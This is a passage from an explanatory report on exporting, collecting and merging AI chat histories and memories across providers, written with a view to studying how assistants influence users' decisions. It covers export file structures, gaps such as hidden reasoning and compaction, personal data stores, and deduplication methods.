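Deleted conversations are a more serious gap. OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore chats the user has deleted, and Meta leaves deleted content out. Temporary chats, which people use to keep conversations out of their history, are probably missing too, since none of the six providers' export instructions mention them. People are likely to delete or hide their most embarrassing or distressing conversations, and an assistant may have influenced them most in those. A record built from exports could therefore understate the assistant's influence.

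### Inside a ChatGPT conversation file

The main file in a ChatGPT export is conversations.json, though large accounts get several numbered files instead. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* lists other files in the export, including one with the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings could be useful for studying influence because they record what the user thought of a reply at the time.

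Each conversation has an identifier, a title, the times when it began and last changed, and a section called "mapping" that holds the messages. Every message in the mapping links to its parent, the message it follows, and to its children, the messages that follow it, so the messages are not stored as a simple ordered list. Each message also has a role (user, assistant, system or tool), the content, a time and often the name of the model. Times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so 1772000000 means 6:13 a.m. UTC on 25 February 2026.

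Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to resign, dislikes the answer and presses the button for a new one. The second reply favours resigning. The user then asks about notice periods, and ChatGPT searches the web before it answers. In simplified form, the file would contain seven messages:

| Message | Parent | Children | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 and 3 | User | Question about resigning |
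| 2 | 1 | None | Assistant | Advice to wait |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Assistant | New reply in favour of resigning |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | User | Question about notice periods |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | Assistant | Request for a web search |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | Tool | Search result |
| 7 | 6 | None | Assistant | Answer about notice periods |

Software can reconstruct the conversation as it ended by starting at message 7 and following the parent links back through 6, 5, 4 and 3 to 1. That path skips message 2, the advice to wait, which is on a separate branch because messages 2 and 3 both answer message 1. Editing an earlier prompt similarly creates a branch.

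Software that kept only the final path would keep only the opinion in favour of resigning. The full file contains one opinion for resigning and one against, and shows that the user asked again after reading the cautious one. Perhaps the user already wanted to resign and was looking for an assistant to agree, rather than being talked into it. Portable AI Memory's *Conversations Schema* keeps the parent and child links in this kind of conversation, so the file can be converted without losing this evidence.

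The tool message is also worth keeping because it records that ChatGPT consulted something outside the conversation before answering. The export may have further details in a separate file of tool messages. Someone who removes these messages to get a clean dialogue can no longer tell which answers followed a search.

An export can also contain replies that the user never read. Gemini drafts three responses to each prompt and shows one by default, but according to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the export tool for workplace administrators includes all three. An employer that assumed the employee had read every draft could overstate the number of replies read by a factor of three.

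### Two kinds of import

In March 2026 Google introduced two ways to bring a user's history with another assistant into Gemini. Users can upload their past conversations, or ask their old assistant to summarise the information it has about them and paste the summary into Gemini. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presented these options as a way to avoid starting over with a new assistant. Google was still promoting both in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

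Uploading an exported chat history preserves far more. The user downloads a ZIP file from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini, which adds the old conversations to its menu, where the user can search and continue them. Gemini accepts up to five files a day, each no larger than 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* says that only the text of the chats transfers, so images and files are left out.

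A person who imports their ChatGPT and Claude histories this way gets something close to a combined record, but Google holds it and may use the imported chats to train its models. If the user uploads a newer export, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites those it had already imported, so anyone who wants a faithful archive also needs to keep the original ZIP files.

At first, Google offered neither import tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reported that Google announced them for UK users on 29 April. So the people with the strongest legal rights to take their histories with them were not the first able to import them into Gemini.

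OpenAI and Anthropic offer less support for importing old transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, students can upload their old conversation file to a chat in a personal account. ChatGPT can then refer to the file within that chat, but it does not recreate the old conversations. Anthropic does not let users import a Claude export into another personal Claude account.

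Anthropic uses the summary method for switching to Claude. The user copies a prompt from Claude, pastes it into the old assistant, and pastes the answer back into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* contains the full prompt. With it, the user asks the old assistant to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned about them, with the date it saved each entry, if available. The assistant is also asked to keep the user's own words where possible and to leave nothing out. Gemini's prompt contains a similar request for the user's words "verbatim where possible", MediaPost reports.

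These instructions are sensible, but the list still depends on what the old assistant generates. Anthropic's prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but that confirmation is also generated, and the user may have no easy way to check it. The dates can also mislead, because an assistant may have saved a memory on a different date from the conversation that led to it. If the assistant has no dates, the list won't include any.

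The biggest loss is the wording of the assistant's replies, which the prompt does not request. Claude then extracts what Anthropic calls "key information" from the text it receives and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) explains this kind of import, but despite the title, importing a summary does lose information.

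In the example of the person thinking of leaving a job, the only record kept from 30 conversations with assistant A might be the line "User plans to leave their job", with no mention that A encouraged this in 18 of them. The new assistant would receive the plan as a plain fact about the user, even if A had helped to create it, and might then encourage it too.

Google's launch material included an example of such a summary, pasted into a mock-up of the import screen. The text is headed "User Onboarding Memory Log" and, in its own words, is "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, uses this example to criticise how AI companies sell memory as a way of "being known". He argues that a log, unlike a friend who knows someone, doesn't forget things or check in with the person, and that it mostly records "what a system decided you meant".

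A mock-up cannot show how accurate real imports are, and users can read and correct the text before they paste it. Gaertner's essay is about marketing and does not propose a way to study influence. But his criticism would apply even to a perfectly accurate summary, because a correct statement of what someone wants now still leaves out how they came to want it.

### What an export usually cannot show

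An assistant's reply depends on more than the messages on the screen. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) describes how much of the rest users cannot access. Earendil develops AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in open sessions. The piece is about the interfaces that developers use to build on AI models, but consumer exports have several of the same gaps.

System instructions are the directions a provider gives the model before the user types anything, such as to sound warm or to suggest professional help when someone mentions self-harm. ChatGPT's export has a role for system messages, but OpenAI does not promise to include the full instructions. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether an assistant's enthusiasm about a plan was a response to this user or the tone it took with everyone.

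Exports also don't usually show which memories the service retrieved for a particular reply. Claude's memory file might contain an entry about the user's debts, but the message fields that Portable AI Memory lists don't link such entries to replies. If Claude advised the user to be cautious about resigning, a reader could guess that the advice was based on that entry, but it might just as well have been based on the user's latest message.

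Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and providers keep most of it from users. Earendil explains that companies encrypt the reasoning they return through developer interfaces, so only the provider can read it. Anthropic can supply readable text, but it is a summary written by a second model. Claude's consumer export, however, includes thinking text and summaries. Reasoning that the user never saw cannot have persuaded them directly, but it could help explain why the assistant said what it did.

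Earendil concedes that encryption can protect privacy, because OpenAI can send the encrypted reasoning to a developer and decrypt it for the next request without having to store it in between. But Earendil objects that OpenAI can read the reasoning either way, so the encryption hides it only from the customer.

When an assistant searches the web, it may read passages from a dozen pages, but the user typically sees only the answer and some links. Claude's export, for instance, lists search results by title and web address. A link does not show which passage the model received, and the page may have changed since the search. If an assistant recommended a medicine because of one misleading paragraph, the export might not contain that paragraph.

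Compaction is the least visible of these problems. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the service may replace the earlier part with a shorter version. Suppose a user mentions a large mortgage early on, the compacted version omits it, and the assistant later encourages them to quit their job. The export would contain the original message, so the assistant would seem to have ignored the mortgage, even though the model no longer had that information.

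Instead of storing the conversation, some developer tools keep an identifier that points to a copy on the provider's servers, and that copy may not last. According to Earendil, Google's newer Gemini interface keeps these copies for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier by default. Someone using a small company's app built on Gemini could find that the app saved the identifier and the final answers but not the steps in between.

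Earendil proposes five tests of whether a session belongs to the user. The user should be able to inspect what the model saw, export a self-contained session, replay it with another model, audit why the system acted, and delete every copy on the provider's servers. Consumer exports partly pass the export test. They do worst on inspection and auditing, which are more important for studying influence.

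### The software around the model

Many of these missing items belong to the harness, a term engineers often use for the software around an AI model. The model is the trained system that turns an input into a reply. The harness prepares the input and handles the result. It includes the memory, the tools for searching or running programs, the user's files and the rules that limit what the system may do. In this usage, an agent is a model plus a harness.

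The Data Transfer Initiative has reconsidered what portability has to cover because of this distinction. In 2023 it imagined people moving their data from one model provider to another. In *The shifting locus of AI portability*, it recognises that long-term personal data was always somewhat separate from the model, because a harness had to load it before each reply. People did not notice this when one company supplied the model and the harness in a single chatbot. The initiative considers chat histories fairly manageable, but finds the data that personalise agents much richer and much harder to locate.

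If different companies supply the model and the harness, the person may have to ask the harness's operator for their memories and files, because the model's developer may not have them. If one company supplies both, separating the data from the service can be technically harder, but the initiative notes that regulators would then have a single company to hold responsible.

The harness also makes it harder to attribute influence to a model. It can alter the model's output before the user sees it, and the same model may give different advice in two apps because only one has loaded a memory of the user's debts. The model version is useful, but a record also needs to name the app and, ideally, preserve what the app supplied to the model.

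### Gaps that matter for switching and for influence

Someone switching assistants mainly needs current information and working files, so the uploads missing from Claude's export and Gemini's inability to import images or project files are a nuisance. They can usually do without old versions of their memory, replies they rejected or the exact minute of each message. They don't need the old provider's system instructions, because the new assistant has its own.

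Old memories and rejected replies are worth keeping for studying influence. Missing replies and deleted chats limit such a study most, because they leave the possible influence itself out of the record. Missing timestamps are the next most serious gap, because they make the order of events unclear.

The person can close some of these gaps by saving dated copies of each assistant's memory, keeping the files they upload and exporting conversations before deleting them. Only the providers can supply the system instructions, the memories behind a given reply and the passages that a search returned. With today's exports, the person who consulted three assistants about leaving a job could probably work out which assistants encouraged them to leave, and in what order, but they would often have to guess why.

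## How would a personal store collect records from several providers?

Someone who exports their history from three assistants has three separate files, and each goes out of date the next time they use that assistant. A personal data store would keep the records in one place under the person's control and, ideally, add new conversations as they happen. Developers have been building such stores for more than a decade. They know how to store the data but have had much more trouble getting companies to supply it and people to use the stores.

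### Personal data stores before chatbots

*openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes an early personal store, developed at MIT's Media Lab, for phone locations, call logs and web searches. A person could run the store on their own server or pay a company to run it.

A music app normally collects data about its users on its own servers and chooses songs there. With openPDS, the data stay in the person's store, and the app installs a small program inside it. The program reads only the data it has permission to use, chooses a song and sends back the title. This method is called SafeAnswers because services receive answers instead of raw data.

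SafeAnswers could also be useful for research on AI influence. In the earlier example of someone deciding whether to leave a job, a researcher could send the store a program that counts the conversations in which an assistant encouraged resignation. The researcher would receive the count, 32, without reading any of the 48 conversations. This works only if the store contains the assistants' replies.

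The first trial of openPDS used smartphones to monitor people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and a comparison group, for a month. Participants rated their comfort with the data collection at an average of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A second trial, still running when the paper appeared, enrolled 70 young parents in and around Trento, Italy. In both trials, researchers recruited the participants and set up the data collection, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would adopt a store on their own.

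Solid, a project started by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, separates services from storage more thoroughly. A presentation to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes three parts that different organisations can run: a service that confirms a person's identity, applications that provide features, and "pods" that hold the data. The person can set permissions for each item in a pod. *Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security & Privacy Obligations* (2022) explains that both the person's own software and outside apps can write to the pod.

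If chatbots worked this way, each would save its conversations to the user's pod, and the user wouldn't have to combine the records. However, the pod would only receive records from providers that supported writing to it.

### Why few people used them

The largest public Solid server attracted between 50,000 and 100,000 sign-ups but had fewer than 100 daily users, or less than 0.2% of sign-ups, according to Carvalho (2024), who ran it for about two and a half years. He mainly blamed bugs, especially in the login system. These are his own rough figures for one server, and they exclude the business customers of Inrupt, a company that sells Solid software.

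Inrupt's best-known project is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Inrupt and a Flemish data company announced in 2021 that they would offer pods to citizens and businesses. When the service launched in May 2023, its only use was sharing diplomas with the recruitment firm Randstad.

People often say they like the idea of a personal data store. In a Flemish survey, 49% of respondents could see themselves using a data vault in the near future, according to the Brussels Times. The BBC commissioned a survey of 1,500 people and a live trial with BBC and Spotify data, and the young participants found the concept attractive, according to Research Live (2023). But the BBC never fully deployed its data store projects (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores*).

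Theys and colleagues surveyed 2,335 Flemish adults about four possible uses of a store. Willingness to share depended heavily on the purpose. For health advice, 85% would share their medical history. Only 38% would share their viewing history for better media recommendations, and 11% would share their social media activity. The survey did not ask about conversations with AI.

In the same study, 17 people tried a prototype and were more willing to use a store than those who had only read a description. But the prototype was a mock-up of a store that already contained the user's data, so it could not test how people would feel about having to collect the data themselves, which may be the hardest part.

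Earlier studies reviewed by Theys and colleagues found that people worried about hacking, cost, the time it would take and their own technical skills. In 2014, the openPDS researchers noted that users and services each wait for the other to adopt a store first. Stanford HAI adds that running one's own pod is awkward and that people will not keep entering data by hand.

A store for studying AI influence would face the same problems, perhaps more severely. A medical store can save someone from filling in a form this week, whereas a record of AI influence might not be useful for months, and its holder might never look at it.

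### The Stanford design

The March 2026 workshop report from Stanford HAI proposes reducing this effort by capturing information, with people's permission, while they use their assistants. The system would first record candidate memories and where they came from. It would then merge duplicates, summarise, and resolve conflicts, while keeping what the user declared separate from what a model inferred.

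The report's example is Alice, a student who has spent months learning mathematics on a service called Math Kingdom and wants to move to Fantasy Academy. She lets the new service see her maths results and learning preferences. Its request would go through all five parts of the design:

1. Fantasy Academy asks for Alice's maths level through the common interface, which outside applications use to search, add, update or delete memories.
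2. The permission service checks the application's credentials and confirms that Alice has allowed it to read these two categories and nothing else.
3. The memory store finds the matching entries, each with a date, source, category and level of confidence. One shows a score of 0.92 for linear equations, and another shows 0.48 for word problems.
4. The router selects what the task requires and removes the rest. If a note on Alice's learning preferences also mentioned her parents' divorce, the router should cut that detail.
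5. The audit log records which entries Fantasy Academy read, and when.

As Alice improves, Fantasy Academy sends new scores back through the interface, and the log records each change. Alice can withdraw her permission at any time, but that does not erase what the service has already received. *Libertas* (2023), a paper on privacy in personal data stores, notes that data is harder to protect once an application has it.

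The audit log would also be useful for studying influence because, unlike most provider exports, it would show which memories each assistant had received before it gave advice, such as advising someone to resign.

The summarising step would lose the same evidence that is lost when importing a memory summary, and labelling entries as declared or inferred would not solve this. If assistant A talked someone into resigning and the person then told assistant B about the decision, the store would correctly label the decision as declared, but the label would not show who first suggested it.

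Nobody can use this system yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its follow-up project, Portable Memory, as a research initiative. The project's Human Context Protocol is meant to be the common interface.

### A shared memory server

A simpler proposal uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. Anthropic developed MCP, and OpenAI and Google have since said they would support it. An assistant can already use MCP to read a calendar or search a database, and could also use it to consult a memory server.

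The Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) outlines two ways for assistants to share memory. In one, they would all use a central memory bank, like the hub that Moure and colleagues describe, much as several devices can share one Dropbox folder. In the other, each assistant keeps its own memory but lets the others query it. The two could also be combined, with some memories in the shared bank and others in a single app.

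Memory servers of this kind exist, but the big providers' apps do not give them access to users' conversation histories. The Social Science Research Council examined five in October 2025 and found that none could read a user's conversations in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. The servers mostly held facts that someone had explicitly saved. One of the five could also use history from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

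The article attributes this to company policy, since MCP already lets users authorise access. That August, Moure and colleagues had similarly criticised OpenAI for denying developers access to a user's ChatGPT memories even if the user consented. A year later, *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) still described the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as separate systems with no shared structure.

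On the technical side, MCP also has no built-in concept of a memory. According to *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard to fill this gap, a developer can connect a memory store to MCP in about fifteen minutes, but the connection loses the distinctions between types of memory and leaves the rules for governing them outside the protocol. Engineers could fix this fairly easily if providers were willing to open their systems.

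### Facts or replies

Even a fully open memory server might collect the wrong material for studying how assistants influence their users. The model usually selects what to save and calls a tool to save it, so the assistants would be choosing the evidence about their own effects.

Memory systems often leave out AI replies on purpose. If an assistant guesses that someone is unhappy at work and stores the guess as evidence, it may treat the guess as fact in later conversations. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of several AI agent systems. One of them, GAIA, has instructions not to count the assistant's own claims as evidence about the user. The Social Science Research Council estimates that in 2025 ChatGPT loaded the user's messages from the last 20 to 40 conversations into each new chat, but not its own replies.

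A store used only for personalisation can leave out the assistants' replies, but studying how assistants influence the person requires them. A store that served both purposes would therefore need to keep full transcripts alongside the facts selected for personalisation. The person could then let assistants read the facts while keeping the transcripts private.

### Four ways to collect transcripts

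The first option is to export histories periodically. Monthly exports from three assistants would take 36 requests a year, or fewer if a provider offers scheduled delivery, and some files would arrive weeks after the request. The record would miss any conversation that the person starts and deletes between two exports.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use their combined exports. Fifteen participants downloaded their data from services such as Amazon, Google and X. An AI agent then tried to pick out what each participant would buy on Amazon in the next three months from a list that included 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, the agent's top five picks included at least one real purchase in 86.6% of tests. Adding Google searches and YouTube activity raised this to 90.0%.

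The gain was modest and the data did not include AI conversations, but the experiment shows that ordinary exports from different companies can be useful when combined. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so participants first removed or obscured sensitive information. Anyone who gave such agents their combined chat histories could reveal to one AI provider what they had told all the others.

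A direct connection to the provider would take much less work. A direct transfer would usually deliver the history in one batch, while a live interface could send each new conversation to the store within seconds. Moure and colleagues take open banking as their model. EU banks must give licensed companies free, real-time access to core account data when customers authorise it. In the United States, a largely voluntary standard supports 114 million customer connections.

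JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has complained that such intermediaries create security risks and strain banks' systems. Moure and colleagues reply that accreditation, limits on the number of requests and clear liability rules can address these concerns. This is plausible for banking, but chat histories are less standardised than bank transactions and often more intimate.

A live interface could provide the most complete record, including conversations on phones and every change to an assistant's memory. But it would contain only what the provider chose to share or was legally required to share. Providers can also withdraw access. Moure and colleagues cite Reddit, Twitter and Meta, which closed or began charging for interfaces that outside developers relied on.

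People can capture conversations on their own device instead of requesting them from the provider. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a Chrome extension that reads conversations from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites as they appear on the screen. Eight people used it for two weeks, and it captured 182 conversations.

BITE can also record how people react to conversations, which exports barely do. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel or careers, the extension prompts the user to rate it. If a related email later appears in Gmail, such as a hotel booking, BITE prompts the user to say whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would change the rating. Participants gave second ratings to 71 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases,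 lowering it in 32 of them.

The researchers built BITE to improve how developers measure people's preferences, and eight participants are too few to show how trust usually changes. But asking people about a reply when they read it is valuable for a record of influence, because they may not remember months later how it seemed to them.

The extension missed conversations in phone apps. It also finds messages by their position in a web page's code, so a provider's redesign could break it until someone updates it. A phone's operating system could capture more, but that might make the phone's manufacturer another holder of the record.

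Missing one device can remove important conversations from the record even when the overall figures barely change. Suppose the person in the job example used assistants A and C in a browser but B only on a phone. The browser would capture 36 of the 48 conversations, 23 of them with encouragement. The share with encouragement would fall only from 67% to 64%, but the record would lose the conversation in which the person pasted A's advice into B and B agreed.

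The remaining option is to use a single client, an app that sends the person's prompts to several models. For *LLMartini*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a website that could put the same question to DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini, and that stored every prompt and reply in one database. In a week, 19 people produced 1,893 valid queries and 8,058 replies. The researchers ran the site, but someone could run similar software on their own computer.

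A single client can record when a person passes one model's answer to another. Users of the website could click "Cite" to include one model's answer in their next question, and the software could save this link so that no one had to infer it from pasted text. A client that the person controls can also save its system instructions and the memories it supplies, which exports often omit, though many providers would still hide some of their models' reasoning.

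A multi-model client is immediately useful, unlike a personal data store. Shi and colleagues surveyed 383 people, with an average age of 24, and found that 93% used two or more models. In a later test with 18 people, LLMartini, a multi-model client, made comparing and combining answers faster and less demanding than switching between separate interfaces. People might adopt such a client for convenience and get a record of their interactions as a by-product.

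However, the client could change the influence it records. The website produced more than four replies per query, so its users may have seen more disagreement between models than they would have in separate apps. Models reached through developer interfaces also lack the consumer apps' memory and instructions, so their advice may differ. The client also works only while companies sell it access. When OpenAI was set to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic temporarily cut off Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models.

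| Method | Completeness | Delay | Effort | Provider's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic exports | Most saved conversations, but no deleted ones and few old memories | Up to 30 days, plus the time between exports | Repeated requests to each provider | Needed, but the main providers already offer exports |
| Direct transfer or live interface | Potentially the best, but limited to what the provider shares | Seconds for a live interface | Low after setup | Needed for as long as the connection lasts |
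| Capture in the browser | Text on supported websites, but not in phone apps | Almost none | Low for users, high for developers | Not needed, though a redesign can break it |
| One client for several models | Everything that passes through the client, but nothing else | Almost none | A change of habits, and usually fees | Needed for access to the models |

A live interface would be the best choice if providers offered one. Until then, exports and a browser extension work best together. The extension can save conversations before the person deletes them, and the exports can add conversations held on phones. Both will contain many of the same conversations, so the person will have to remove duplicates.

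### Interactions that escape collection

All four methods assume that the person knows they are using an AI system. This may be unclear to someone using a search engine, because results now often begin with an AI-generated summary. Someone could search for "Should I quit without savings?", read the summary and close the page. A log of searches, clicks and visited pages would contain the question but not the AI's answer.

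*SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that saves these summaries from Google and Bing, with a copy of the results page. The extension captured the summaries correctly in a small technical test. It also records scrolling and the text under the mouse pointer, which gives some indication of what the person read. It works only in desktop browsers based on Chromium, such as Chrome or Edge, and needs an update whenever a change to a search engine's layout affects it.

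SearchLog, by He and colleagues, is designed for laboratory sessions that a researcher starts and stops. They decided against continuous monitoring because the logs can contain private searches and almost anything the person types. But someone who wants to find every AI summary they have read would need continuous monitoring, and would have to keep a record of nearly all their browsing to capture the small part that came from AI.

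AI-written text on other pages is harder to find because it often has no label. A browser can save an article, a product review or a colleague's email, but it usually can't identify who or what wrote it. In the diary study by Pyo and colleagues, one participant drafted workplace reports with ChatGPT. That participant could export the conversations behind the reports, but colleagues who read the reports couldn't, and may not have known that ChatGPT was involved.

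Other people's agents create a similar gap. If a recruiter's agent emails someone to persuade them to take a job, the recipient can keep the email, but the recruiter's instructions, the agent's earlier drafts and its reasons for choosing a particular argument stay in the recruiter's account or with the agent's provider. The recipient has no account with that provider, so they have no history to export.

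Some AI influence leaves no digital record for the person to collect. If someone is thinking of resigning, their partner might ask an assistant about it and repeat the answer over dinner. The person could record what their partner said in a dated note, but only if they knew it came from an AI and thought it worth writing down.

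## Can the collected records be merged, and can others trust them?

Software can merge records from several assistants if each entry includes enough information about where it came from. Giving other people a reason to trust the merged record is harder, because the person who holds it can change entries or leave them out.

### What a common format must carry

Providers' files differ in structure, so the software first has to convert them to one format. To be useful for tracing influence, that format needs seven pieces of information about each entry:

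| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Speaker | An assistant's advice looks like the person's own idea |
| Provider | Two replies from one company's system look like independent opinions |
| Model version | The effect of a new model looks like a change in the person |
| Time | Nobody can tell which assistant suggested resigning first |
| Conversation | A reply loses the question that prompted it |
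| Source | Nobody can trace the entry to the export, browser capture or note it came from |
| Quotation or inference | An assistant's guess looks like something the person said |

Converters can only preserve what the exports contain. Create Context Graph's *Chat Import Schema* describes a tool that converts Claude and ChatGPT histories into one structure. Its conversation entries include a model name only for ChatGPT, and that name is the default model's, which may not have written every reply.

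A common format may matter less than it used to. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggested that AI services might accept data in any format and work out what it means. In August 2026 the initiative argued that the biggest barrier to portability is trust, not data formats, partly because AI can now write software to translate between formats.

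This is convincing for someone switching assistants, since the new assistant can use an old chat even if the translation drops a few timestamps. Someone tracing influence, though, may need those timestamps as evidence. AI can write the converter, but someone still has to decide what it must preserve and check that it does.

### The conversation schema and Portable Memory

The Data Transfer Initiative's AI Conversation Schema is a format for transcripts, covering messages, context and metadata. It grew out of Pi's 2024 export. At the time, the initiative hoped several companies would eventually agree on a shared data model. In March 2026 it said it had shipped such a model with Inflection, but it named no other provider that had adopted it.

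Portable Memory, which Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at the software company MacPaw proposed in July 2026, is mainly a format for AI memory. An export is a folder, called a bundle, containing text files of records, a list of contents, checksums for detecting damage and an optional digital signature. The 15 default record types include facts, documents and "episodes", which are timestamped pieces of knowledge. When a fact changes, the new version supersedes the old one without overwriting it, so software can reconstruct what the memory contained on an earlier date. This would preserve the outdated preferences that matter for tracing influence.

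The format also preserves fields and record types that the receiving program does not recognise. MacPaw's software can import ChatGPT's conversation file and Claude's memory files, and it keeps anything that fits no record type as metadata. Programs that don't recognise the preserved information can't use it.

When someone deletes a record in Portable Memory, the software creates a marker listing the record's identifier, the time, the reason, who deleted it and which derived entries were deleted with it. Programs apply these markers before they add any records, so an old backup cannot bring deleted data back.

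Applying deletion markers during a merge protects privacy but could damage an archive. If a person asked an assistant to forget something and later merged that assistant's bundle into their own record, the marker could delete their archived copy. They would need to keep an untouched original. The marker is still useful because it shows that something existed and when it was removed.

MacPaw has implemented the format in Python and Swift, and the two programs produce identical files and pass the same 26 tests of how they write data. But because the same author wrote both, these results do not show that an outsider could build a compatible program from the specification. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is not yet "independently implemented, neutrally governed, widely adopted". The only product that uses the format is MacPaw's own memory system.

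They also list unsolved design problems. Two affect merging directly: what to do when two programs edit the same entry at once, and how to link an entry to its source by content. A third is how to give a service access to only part of a memory.

The two formats could work together. The conversation schema suits transcripts, and Portable Memory suits dated copies of what each assistant remembered.

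### Drafts at the IETF and W3C

Several related proposals are IETF drafts, which expire after six months at most. One of them, *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (Minh, 2026), is due to expire on 16 December. Its sample entry, "User prefers PostgreSQL over MongoDB", has a date and a category. The format defines no field for the speaker, model or conversation, so a reader could not tell whether the user stated this preference or an assistant inferred it.

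Other drafts cover whole conversations. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose signed records of an agent's messages, tool use and reasoning that would work across vendors. An IETF working group is developing vCon, a general container for conversations. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests using it to move or archive histories. Under *vCon Overview* (2026), each container has a unique identifier and dates, and can refer to the version it redacts or amends. A reader of a shortened conversation could learn from this reference that a longer one exists.

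W3C hosts a community group on AI agent memory. Under W3C's *Charter* (2026), which the group adopted in June, it will write use cases, guidance and tests for a memory protocol under consideration at the IETF, and it will not define a competing protocol in the meantime. Community groups do not produce official W3C standards, and this one deals with stored memories rather than transcripts.

### How to merge the files

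The first step is to link the person's accounts. Someone may have one ChatGPT account at home and another at work, and share a Gemini account with a partner. The software should keep each provider's original identifiers, as Portable AI Memory's conversation format does, and add a label for the person. If an account is shared, the person may have to mark their own conversations by hand. Identifiers also link messages to attachments. *ChatGPT Export Format* describes attachments scattered across several folders and conversations that refer to them by internal identifiers. If a converter dropped those identifiers, a question would lose its link to the document it was about.

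Next, the software has to convert all times to the same time zone. Suppose that on a summer evening in London, A gives its advice at 20:50 and the person pastes it into B at 20:55. If A's file uses local time and B's uses UTC, B's file will record the paste at 19:55. Software that read both as UTC would place the paste 55 minutes before the advice, so A would appear to have followed B.

The same message may also arrive in two monthly exports and a browser capture. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Open infrastructure* describes a similar problem with contacts, which can multiply each time someone syncs a phone with an email service. The provider's message identifier is the best way to recognise a duplicate. In Minh's format, the receiving program ignores an entry that arrives again with the same identifier, content and creation date.

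When a browser capture has no identifier, software can look for duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Identical text always produces the same hash, and changing even a comma almost certainly produces a different one. A proposal on the funding site Manifund, *interoperable agent memory*, would use hashes to recognise the same message collected through two agents. It would also test its converters on saved sample files, so that a change in a vendor's format causes a visible failure instead of an unnoticed loss of history.

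Software that finds duplicates by text alone can remove too much. Someone may type "yes" five times in a month, and those are five separate messages. Someone may also paste provider A's advice into a prompt to provider B, and software that removed repeated text across providers could delete the advice from that prompt. Two entries should therefore count as duplicates only if their text, provider, conversation, speaker and approximate time all match.

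The merged file should also keep ChatGPT's branches, so that if a person rejected a cautious reply and got an encouraging one instead, the file contains both.

Finally, the software can look for text the person copied between assistants. One method is to split each reply into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and search for them in later prompts to other assistants. A long match suggests the person pasted the reply, but a single matching run could just be a common phrase. This method misses paraphrases and screenshots, and if both assistants quoted the same web page, it can mistake the shared passage for copying. A multi-model client such as LLMartini avoids some of this guesswork because it can save a link when the user clicks "Cite".

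### An echo in the job example

In the hypothetical example of someone deciding whether to leave a job, assistant B encouraged resignation in 9 of 12 conversations. Suppose the software finds that 6 of those 9 began with text pasted from assistant A, and that none of B's other conversations did.

| B's conversations | Total | Replies encourage leaving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with text from A | 6 | 6 | 100% |
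| Did not begin with text from A | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All | 12 | 9 | 75% |

B's apparent support falls from 75% to 50% when the conversations that began with A's text are left out, so part of its agreement was repeated from A. Leaving out those six conversations lowers the figure for all three assistants from 67% (32 of 48) to 62% (26 of 42).

The six encouraging replies should not all be attributed to A's text. B encouraged leaving in half of its other conversations, so it might have done so in about three of these six anyway. The person may also have pasted A's advice mainly on days when they already wanted to leave. The merged record alone cannot show what caused B's replies.

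The software must search all 12 conversations for pasted text, not just the encouraging ones. Suppose two of B's three other conversations had also begun with text from A. Only four conversations would then be free of it, and three of those, or 75%, would encourage leaving. That is the same share as before, so there would be no sign of an echo.

### How derived memories go wrong

The figure of 32 out of 48 depends on how encouragement is defined. Someone has to recalculate it if the person finds a missing export, deletes a conversation or decides that a balanced list of pros and cons should not count as encouragement. AI memory contains many similar conclusions, and they can become wrong without anyone noticing.

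*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with synthetic data. Each imaginary person's data covered a year of emails, messages, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes, about 1,500 to 1,650 events in all. An AI model derived 48 memory entries from these. Most were simple facts, such as the person's employer, but six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" could mean everyone the person had at least a certain number of one-off meetings with in a recent period.

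The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They revised or deleted records, changed the definitions, replaced the model that wrote the memory, or moved the memory to another product. They had set the correct answers in advance, so a program could mark the results.

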